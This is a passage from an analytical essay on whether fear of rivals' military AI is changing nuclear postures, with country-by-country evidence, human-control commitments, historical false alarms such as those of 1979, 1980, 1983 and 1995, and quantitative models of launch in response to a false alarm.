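Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating after the leaders are dead, is much older than the present worry about rivals' AI. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on both nuclear weapons and AI, says that Russia is the only country with such a system and keeps it because it does not trust its own people to carry out the order to retaliate. He says the danger of an attack that kills the leadership makes this problem worse, and neither reason involves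 a rival's AI.

Fear of AI could still give Moscow a new reason to keep or extend Perimeter. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI with much of the precision of the 2026 American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, and Russian planners have presumably noticed. But there is no sign so far of a change to Perimeter that fear of AI could explain.

### The United States

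American governments have discussed changing their nuclear posture more than they have changed it. The Biden administration signalled that it might load some or all of its reserve warheads to counterbalance Russia and China, but it did not, and neither did the Trump administration in its first year. The Trump administration also published no nuclear posture review in 2025. New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. According to The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*, Trump refused to extend it and the State Department pointed to China's build-up. Kristensen and Korda think that Washington may now deploy more warheads. In every case, the reason is the size and shape of rival arsenals.

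American launch options have also stayed much the same. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. The replacement for the Minuteman III, the American silo-based missile, is at least four years behind schedule, so the existing missiles will remain in service until at least 2050. Until they are retired, a president can launch them before they are hit.

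The Pentagon is using AI as a tool in modernising the nuclear command system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a project at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The purposes are to cope with too much data and to avoid false alarms, and neither is related to fear of a rival's AI.

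American missile defence matters here because other countries fear it. RNA Media, a news site, reports an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's proposed system. The New Republic describes a related idea, "left of launch", which means stopping missiles before they take off. A 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy used the term, and the methods now include cyberattack, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. In 2019, a Pentagon review made such attacks a formal part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American claim that it was defensive.

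AI makes the threat of a strike on a state's missiles more serious because it can help an attacker find them. The American company Rhombus Power has a $200 million Air Force contract for AI software to support strategic decisions, and it reportedly tracks North Korean launches for a government client. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the widespread use of AI to find and continuously watch other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising. His warning is evidence that rivals may come to fear AI, but not that any state has changed its posture.

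Some Americans have begun to fear that AI will expose their own submarines. McGuire thinks the United States can't count on hiding a vessel hundreds of feet long over the next five to ten years, because AI will be able to find it from much fainter signals. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the White House National Security Council, doubts that transparent oceans are close, but says even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the country deploys its nuclear weapons. Of all the people quoted on any country's posture, these two most directly connect AI with the safety of their own side's forces. But McGuire would not cancel the new Columbia-class submarines, and neither man describes a posture change that has happened.

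### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India has about 190 warheads, which analysts long assumed it stored separately from its launchers. Kristensen and Korda now think that it may have put a small number on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. They see its habit of sealing missiles in canisters as another sign that it may no longer store all its warheads separately. The commonly cited figure for the deployment is 12 warheads, but IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* stresses that the Indian government has not acknowledged the estimate or any change of doctrine. South Asian Voices (2026) attributes the shift mainly to India's wish to counter China's nuclear advances, and also to its wish to be ready for a crisis with Pakistan. Saalman finds Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI. Their statements on military AI are mostly about drones, borders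 and conventional warfare.

Pakistan has stayed at about 170 warheads while developing a missile with several warheads and weapons for use at sea. In May 2025, Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. If Pakistan fears for its nuclear forces, conventional precision weapons are reason enough. There is a little evidence that AI could add to the fear. According to The New Republic, officials at the company Rhombus told *Politico* that they had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear preparations but was harmless. The software may have made that crisis safer, but a Pakistani planner would also learn from the story that a foreign company's AI was watching the bases.

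Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 90. It is testing manoeuvrable missiles that can evade missile defences. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law is the closest any state has come in recent years to announcing a new predelegation of launch authority, and it responds to the danger of losing the leadership. North Korea had reason to fear interference with its missiles before AI was much of an issue, because the Obama administration's left-of-launch operations had disrupted its tests.

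Britain and France are also strengthening their forces and co-operating more closely, partly because of the second Trump administration's statements about NATO. AI is not among the reasons that Kristensen and Korda report.

### Grading the evidence

The table sets out the changes, and one change that has not happened, with the grade each deserves.

| State | Change in posture | Reasons given by officials or analysts | Evidence of an AI motive |
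|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 350 new silos, growing stockpile | Survival of the force, political weight, perhaps conventional strike | Inferred, weakly |
| China | Early-warning satellites, drills for fast launch | Survival of the force; Russia and the United States do the same | Inferred, weakly |
| Russia | Renewed investment in silos, leaning towards launch during an attack | American threats to mobile missiles | Inferred, as one of several technologies |
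| Russia | Wider conditions for nuclear use, 2024 | War in Ukraine | Absent |
| Russia | Poseidon | American counterforce and missile defence | Absent |
| Russia | Perimeter | Distrust of its own personnel, attack on the leadership | Absent |
| United States | Possible deployment of more warheads | Russian and Chinese arsenals | Absent |
| United States | AI in warning and command systems | Too much data, false alarms | Absent |
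| United States | None yet for submarines | Former officials fear AI tracking | Named, but no change to explain |
| India | Some warheads probably at sea | China first, then Pakistan | Absent |
| Pakistan | New delivery systems | India | Absent |
| North Korea | More warheads, law on automatic launch | Missile defence, attack on the leadership | Absent |

No entry is graded "stated". The three inferred entries all concern states that worry about the survival of their forces, as we would expect from the theoretical arguments. These changes also have good explanations that don't involve AI. The United States and Russia adopted early warning and quick launch long before anyone worried about machine learning, so China may be following the same path as it becomes rich enough to afford it.

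### Commitments to human control

Fear could lead governments to hand the launch decision to a machine, and some have made promises that limit this. In 2021, a commission on AI chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a public statement, and he recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea odd. He says it went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had more pressing matters to argue about. In the review, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

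In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi considers it a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but would not call it an agreement. AI Frontiers calls it an agreement that was easy to reach, because neither leader would ever have considered handing that decision to AI. Scharre and Depp regard it as a valuable first step. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper went back to calling for human control over "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones.

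The US Congress put the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads this language as going further than the earlier statements because it refers to positive human actions in carrying out decisions on nuclear use, which suggests that a battlefield commander with delegated authority would also have to act in person. Congress has also encouraged the use of AI in supporting roles, such as combining data from sensors and intelligence. A Pentagon spokesman has since confirmed that the policy on human control is unchanged.

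There is some evidence that behaviour matches the promises. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but it is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Any such request would probably be secret, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

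Giving nuclear AI a low priority does little to reassure a state that fears American AI, because the threat to its launchers comes from AI in conventional war. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. AI Frontiers describes a long hunt in that war, in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before loitering American drones found and destroyed them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi imagines using similar conventional weapons against mobile launchers, which would free nuclear warheads for other targets. He sees a possible saving and even an opening for arms control. A Chinese officer listening to the interview would more likely take it as a plan to disarm China.

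The promises also don't restrict most posture changes. A state can keep all of them while it adopts launch on warning, doubles its arsenal or gives launch authority to human commanders. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still satisfy them, because a human is in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* reports that states broadly agree on human control but not on what it means in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* asks the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment and to take steps away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Those steps would do more to prevent mistaken launches, but no government in the table has agreed to them.

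### What public evidence cannot show

The procedures that matter most for risk are secret. Outsiders can count silos from space, but they don't know how long a launch order takes to reach a crew, how much evidence a leader would demand before launching, or who could order a launch if the leader were dead. Even simple facts about readiness are uncertain. US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues privately that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on some patrols, but no public evidence confirms it. A state could shorten its launch procedure because it feared a rival's AI, and analysts might not learn of it for years.

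Governments also choose their stated reasons for effect. Admitting that AI could easily find its missiles would reveal a state's weakness, so we should expect governments to stay silent about AI whether or not it worries their leaders. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that they don't fear it. Blaming missile defence, by contrast, puts pressure on the United States to limit it. Rivals' threat assessments are slanted too. American intelligence projected in 1984 that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official and unofficial reports often repeat one another until a guess looks like a finding.

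Even with full access to the archives, mixed motives would make it hard to isolate the effect of fear of AI. SIPRI (2026), in the press release for its yearbook, says that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, a motive that differs from survival but leads to many of the same purchases. A Chinese planner who wanted more silos in 2019 could have cited American missile defence, accurate conventional weapons, ageing missiles, better satellites and the software that interprets their images. He would not have needed to decide which mattered most, and we might not be able to tell from the minutes of the meeting. Dates help a little, because fear of AI cannot have caused decisions made before it was common, such as those behind Perimeter and the original American and Russian alert postures. Dates do not rule it out for China's silos or early-warning satellites,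 since the Tsinghua scholars were already writing about AI and first strikes in 2018.

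## The record of false alarms and near misses

Launch on warning is risky because warnings are sometimes wrong. How much risk it adds depends on how often false warnings occur, how convincing they look and what has kept leaders from acting on them. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States around 1980, long before any government had reason to fear a rival's AI. It shows how warning systems fail and which safeguards a state would give up if it adopted launch on warning out of fear, but not what effect fear of AI has had.

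### The American warning ladder

American officers judged a possible attack in up to three conference calls, each with more senior people on the line. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating a run of false alarms. Four command posts took part: NORAD, the American-Canadian command in Colorado, which analysed the warning data; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland.

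When sensors picked up something that might be a missile, the duty officers held a Missile Display Conference to compare their data. If the NORAD commander thought the threat might be real, a Threat Assessment Conference followed, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order precautions like preparing bombers for take-off. If the threat persisted, the officers would call a Missile Attack Conference, which included the president. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis on the warning system, reports that nobody had ever called one.

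An alarm was more credible when satellites and radars agreed, because what causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The NORAD commander normally reported high confidence in an attack only if both had detected it. In Marsh's timeline, radar confirmed a missile fired from Soviet territory 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, which left the president roughly 14 to 20 minutes to decide. For a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast, waiting for radar left him at most two and a half minutes.

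NORAD needed less evidence from its sensors in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, quote the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough to indicate an attack. Once intelligence pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD could even count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Russian procedures allow an attack signal based on radar alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria for identifying the missiles. A state that feared AI-assisted hacking of its warning network would have a new reason to treat an outage as a sign of attack.

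### The counts for 1977 to 1983

The only public figures on how often officers held these conferences cover seven years. Marsh obtained them from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
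| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The duty officers considered 999 possible threats in seven years, or about 143 a year. Six of them, about one in 170, went to a Threat Assessment Conference. The nearly 17,800 routine conferences dealt with events that nobody thought threatening or with changes to the sensors.

Marsh attributes the sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for holding a conference, so the rise doesn't mean that the system was getting worse. The zeros in the last column are also hard to interpret, because after 1980 the NORAD commander would probably look for a fault before going any further if the radar or satellite station had nothing on its own display. An error that led to a Threat Assessment Conference in 1979 might therefore have gone no further than a display conference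 in 1982.

Marsh writes that no false alarms occurred after 1980, but she counts only those that led to a Threat Assessment Conference. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in its 1985 testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs. Blair also found that failures continued after 1980 without setting off any alert measures. Models of a launch in response to a false alarm start from a false alarm rate, so their results depend on whether the modeller uses six serious alarms in seven years or none in the last three of those years.

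Even the six events were very different. Hart and Goldwater give the causes of the four that occurred in 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles for training, and one at first seemed to threaten the United States. Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two events.

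### Four alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its computers. Baum and colleagues repeat the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to a set of declassified documents, calls that a distortion. The test software somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

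NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. The officers held a Threat Assessment Conference but ended it after six minutes because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and didn't get the money, but it had one by the following autumn.

News of the alarm may have travelled further than the formal procedure did. In his memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates recalls that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this story to November 1979, although the hour would also fit the alarm of 3 June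 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

In the June alarm, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more of them. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The four command posts soon agreed that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed without any sensible pattern, and the posts had different figures. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference anyway, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As part of the conference's routine, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way. The six serious alarms in the table therefore include one that the officers had already rejected.

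The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater don't list a Threat Assessment Conference for that day. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, also reports a six-second incident on 28 May, which the operators immediately recognised as an error.

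NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report. It also installed a screen that let its officers see what it was sending to the other posts, which they had been unable to do before. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before alerting the crews.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly thought the warning was false and did not report it to his superiors. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Barrett and colleagues treat the event as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. The comparison can only refer to how serious the signal looked, since by Baum and colleagues' account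 no senior officer discussed it. The alarm came a few weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, while Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

The alarm that reached the highest level came in peacetime, on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway whose flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The Russians feared a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would blind their radars before a larger attack. Their nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a launch. The alarm ended when Russian satellites detected no further launches. The rocket was carrying a scientific experiment, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. Barrett and colleagues treat this as the equivalent of a Missile Attack Conference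 in which the leaders decided not to fire, and they know of no other such case.

These cases suggest that a launch-on-warning rule requiring evidence from only one family of sensors would not have allowed a launch during the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980, because no sensor had detected an attack. Officers in a hurry might not have checked this, however. The rule would have allowed a launch in 1983, on satellite data, and in 1995, on radar data. The safeguards in those two cases were a sceptical officer and the time to wait for other evidence, and less decision time would have weakened both.

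### Sixty incidents and how close they came

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents from 1945 to 2018 that might have led to nuclear war. They thought it was perhaps the largest such dataset at the time. One entry is the Second World War, in which nuclear weapons were used. They classify 29 entries as deliberate escalations in wars and crises and five as unintended escalations. Another 11 involve nuclear accidents, loss of control over weapons, or attempts by terrorists and criminals to get nuclear weapons or material. The remaining 15 are false alarms.

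The dataset does not score how close each incident came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues leave that to later research because, they say, it depends on subtle historical interpretation and experts disagree. Their entry on the Soviet submarine B-59 shows the difficulty, because accounts of the incident conflict. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and an officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing it on purpose.

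Baum and colleagues cite two opposing views. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in a 2014 report for the British think tank Chatham House that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War has. People can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about how close it came. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had caught the computer's mistake, as they were supposed to. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan asked what would have happened in the same events if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations with Moscow had been tenser. He thought that jumpier officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

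Hart and Goldwater have the better case on the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980. The officers had several independent reasons to doubt the data, and launching a missile would have taken many more steps. Sagan's question is more useful for estimating annual risk, because much of that risk comes from crises, while nearly all the detailed evidence comes from calmer times. One false alarm in the dataset, from the Cuban crisis, is less reassuring. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile about to hit Florida. They had confused a satellite with a test tape running at the same time, and discovered the mistake only after the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

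That no false alarm has led to war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Baum and colleagues point out that a large nuclear war might have left few people, or none, to study the record. Researchers can therefore only see a record in which every false alarm ended well, whether the danger was small or large.

### What the record leaves out

The yearly counts come from one country's warning system over seven years. Barrett and colleagues found no comparable figures for the Soviet Union or Russia. They assume the systems and launch procedures in both countries have stayed broadly the same since about 1975, which lets them use the old numbers for later decades. This assumption is hard to check, since the sensors and computers of the early 1980s are now more than 40 years old.

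Even the American figures are incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of computer or communications faults that sent out false information. Its officials told Hart and Goldwater that such faults might occur two or three times a year, more often than officers held Threat Assessment Conferences.

Of the 15 false alarms in the dataset, ten were American, four Soviet or Russian, and one French. In the French case, in 1966, a short circuit made a display show an order for immediate take-off, and a bomber left carrying a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues think they have found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is more open and researchers have studied it more. The dataset contains no false alarms from China, India or Pakistan. Its entries on India and Pakistan describe four wars and crises, and the main one involving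 a nuclear-armed China is the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union.

The gap matters most for China, which may be moving towards launch on warning with satellites and radars that have little operating history. New warning systems have made mistakes before. In 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, supposedly with 99.9 per cent certainty. NORAD dismissed the report, partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York. The NORAD computer system that failed in November 1979 had begun operating that year. China might therefore have more false alarms in its first years than the American average suggests. But it can buy better electronics and study other countries' mistakes, and Baum and colleagues expect technical glitches to become rarer if governments buy their equipment wisely.

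### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

Scharre and Depp, among others, think AI could either help or harm early warning. Past alarms give a rough idea of where it would help. Some happened because a sensor detected something harmless, such as the moon, sunlight on clouds or a falling piece of rocket. The Northrop Grumman software that Agahi described, which examines an object's speed, shape and altitude, is meant for this kind of problem. Other alarms happened because a known explanation didn't reach the people watching the screens. A system that combined launch notices, satellite orbits and radar tracks might have identified the Norwegian rocket if someone had given it Norway's notice.

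AI would have helped less with the two American computer failures. An algorithm that relied on NORAD's outgoing messages in June 1980 would have received the same false numbers as SAC's officers. It could have caught the mistake by comparing those numbers with the direct feed from the satellites and radars, but SAC's officers could make the same comparison themselves, and later had instructions to do so.

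Training an algorithm to recognize a nuclear missile attack would also be difficult, because no warning system has ever recorded a real one. The algorithm would have to learn from missile tests and simulations, and it would have to be extremely accurate. In 1983, the duty officers considered 255 possible threats and sent none of them on to a Threat Assessment Conference. An algorithm that wrongly classified a hypothetical 1% of those threats as attacks would have produced two or three serious false alarms that year. To match the officers' record over all seven years, it would need to be wrong less than once in about 170 cases.

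Better analysis does not necessarily reduce false alarms. Marsh explains that a warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and that reducing one error tends to increase the other. Better software makes this tradeoff less severe, but a government still has to decide how sensitive the system should be. A government that feared a sudden AI-assisted attack on its missiles would probably try to miss nothing. It might use better software to detect fainter signs of attack, and end up with as many false alarms as before, or more. Fear of AI would then make false alarms more frequent than they would otherwise be, even if the government kept its launch rules unchanged.

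The number of false alarms also affects how people respond to them. In 1980, the officers recognised the false data partly because the figures jumped about and differed from one command post to another. Software that combined the same data into one assessment could hide those inconsistencies. If the software had been right for years, the officers would have had little practice in doubting it. Scharre and Depp describe this danger in operators who learn to trust a machine. Officers could also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful correction, because armed forces may distrust good systems after bad experiences, as Horowitz points out.

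AI would probably reduce the everyday false alarms caused by natural events and harmless objects, at least in countries with long experience of their sensors. It is much less clear that it would reduce the rare alarms that reach a head of state, which are the ones that could start a war. A rival could also feed false data to the system. Past alarms were all accidental, so they are little help in estimating how often that would work.

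## Models of a launch in response to a false alarm

To estimate the risk of a launch in response to a false alarm, a modeller has to multiply the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm survives checking and the chance that leaders then launch because of it. Several researchers have done this for the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Their models don't include AI, but they do include three things that a state afraid of AI might change: how much evidence it demands before launching, how many minutes its leaders have to decide, and how much of the time its forces are ready to fire. The models can therefore give a rough idea of how much each change would multiply the risk.

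### Early estimates

The first models left little room for human judgement. Marsh describes one by Bernard Bereanu that treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one interlocked machine that a single false alarm could set off. In a 1984 model, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. They assumed a country would launch automatically if it couldn't explain the alarm before its last chance to use its missiles. Marsh objected that people check the data at every step, and that the computers that report an attack are separate from those that control a launch.

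Her own calculation compares launch on warning with launch under attack in peacetime. For launch on warning, she used the six Threat Assessment Conferences in NORAD's figures to estimate about one false alarm a year. This is how often a president might have to decide whether to launch, rather than how often he would launch.

Under launch under attack, a false alarm from the satellites would have to overlap with an unrelated one from the radars. A missile from Soviet territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at a rate of one a year, the chance of this is

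P ≈ 27 / 525,600 = 0.00005

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The expected wait for such a coincidence is about 19,500 years. For missiles fired from submarines, the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years.

On these figures, moving from launch under attack to launch on warning would make a dangerous false alarm almost 20,000 times as frequent. Neither frequency is reliable. Marsh defines launch on warning as requiring the sensor site to confirm the threat, but she reports that the sites showed no launch in any of the six cases. The Senate investigation suggests that real objects caused at least two of them, so one a year is too high, though perhaps not by much.

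The figure for launch under attack is much too low, because satellites and radars can be wrong at the same time. Barrett points out that some events could look like an attack to both, such as the launch of an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead. A fault outside the sensors, like the bad chip of June 1980, can cause a false alarm even when both sensors work.

False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis, because leaders expect the worst and require less evidence of an attack. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that leaders in a serious crisis would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to have no choice but to adopt it. They estimated that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in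 about half of lengthy crises.

A rough calculation, not made by Wallace and colleagues, shows how this could happen. NORAD's officers considered about 143 possible threats a year, or 12 in 30 days. If officers couldn't explain one in 17 of these before time ran out, the chance of at least one such alarm in the month would be about 50 per cent. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur, which is needed to turn their result into an annual rate. Sennott wrote a separate chapter on overlapping false alarms, which later modellers used to estimate how long an alarm lasts.

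### The fault tree

In 2013, Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to model a launch in response to a false alarm. Engineers use this method to estimate how often a nuclear power plant might fail. The modeller starts with the bad outcome, lists the events that could produce it, and notes whether any one of them is enough or several must happen together.

These models cover a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm, whether in calm times or in a crisis. In either case, a serious false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the head of state, and the head of state must decide to launch.

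The alarms come from three sources. One, which I will call a serious alarm, is the kind of event that led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

Another source is a minor alarm, a possible threat that would normally go no further than a display conference. Barrett and colleagues include minor alarms only in a crisis, and only if officers cannot explain them in time. Minor alarms were about as frequent and as long as sensor outages, so their model treats such an alarm like a lost sensor, which NORAD could count as a sign of attack. The last source is a terrorist's nuclear explosion that resembles an attack by the other country.

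The annual rate of mistaken launches is then

rate = Σ (rate of alarm type i × p₁ × p₂ × …)

where each p is the probability that one of the necessary conditions holds for that type of alarm, and the sum runs over all types. The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate. If one alarm in 100 reaches the head of state, for example, those alarms also arrive at random, at a hundredth of the rate.

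Barrett and colleagues used NORAD's alarm rates for both countries. They put the annual chance of a crisis between the two at 0 to 6 per cent. They took 2 per cent as the most likely value because there had been one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in about 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. Under these assumptions, the two countries would be in crisis for an average of about 0.16 per cent of the time, or 14 hours a year.

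The hardest inputs are the probabilities of things that have never happened, such as a leader launching on a false alarm. If an event has had n opportunities to happen and never has, they describe its probability p by the distribution

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

If every value between 0 and 1 is at first equally likely for p, the probability that an opportunity leads to a launch, and n opportunities then pass without one, Bayes' rule gives p an average value of 1/(n + 2). For calm times, Barrett and colleagues count one opportunity, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, so the average is one in three. They know of no such case in a crisis, so n is zero and the average is one in two.

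They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs drawn from these ranges. The table gives the estimated annual probability that either country launches by mistake.

| | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The mean is well above the median because a minority of runs produced very high values. Terrorism makes little difference. In the version where leaders might believe an alarm at any time, ordinary false alarms reach a head of state at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for alarms caused by terrorists.

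About half of the 2 per cent comes from crises, although they take up only 0.16 per cent of the time. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm. A posture change can add a lot of risk even if it affects only crises, and so can one that applies crisis rules in ordinary times.

### The effect of losing minutes

Decision time enters the model through the minor alarms. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time officers need to explain an alarm varies at random around an average y, so that most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. If leaders have w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is

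P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

The paper's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Its most likely value for w is 16 minutes for Russian leaders who see signs of missiles from the American mainland and follow launch on warning. With these values, the formula leaves 1.0 per cent of alarms still unexplained when the decision time runs out. Cutting w to 10 minutes would raise that share to 5.7 per cent, and each 2.4 minutes lost doubles it. At 143 minor alarms a year, the number still unexplained would rise from about 1.5 to about 8.

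Fear of AI could leave leaders fewer minutes to decide whether to launch. A government might set an earlier deadline for the decision if it expected AI-assisted hackers to slow its launch order, or if it feared that the first warheads would destroy its command posts sooner than it had thought. Barrett and colleagues also assume that leaders facing an unexplained minor alarm use all the time they have, but a frightened leader might decide sooner.

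The multiplier depends heavily on y, which ranges from 1 to 6 minutes in the model. When y is 6 minutes, cutting decision time from 16 minutes to 10 raises the unresolved share from 7 to 19 per cent, a multiplier of 2.7. When y is 1 minute, the same cut gives a multiplier of about 400 but adds very little danger, because the unresolved share is still only 0.005 per cent.

Only the ratio of w to y matters in this formula, so shortening the average check helps as much as a proportional increase in decision time. If better software cut the average check from 3.5 minutes to 2.2, a state could reduce its decision time from 16 minutes to 10 without leaving more alarms unexplained. Worse sensors would lengthen the check. When Barrett wrote his RAND paper, Russia had only one working early-warning satellite, and he thought such gaps made misperception more likely. If they lengthened the average check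 from 3.5 minutes to 6, the effect would be the same as cutting decision time from 16 minutes to about 9.

A faster launch procedure can also reduce the danger for a state that already plans to launch before impact. Marsh allowed three minutes to send and carry out an American launch order, but thought six minutes was more realistic given shock and confusion. Cutting the time from six minutes to three would let the president decide later, which by the formula would reduce the unresolved share by more than half. For a state that had planned to ride out an attack, a faster procedure could increase the danger by making it possible to launch on a warning.

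### Submarines and alert levels

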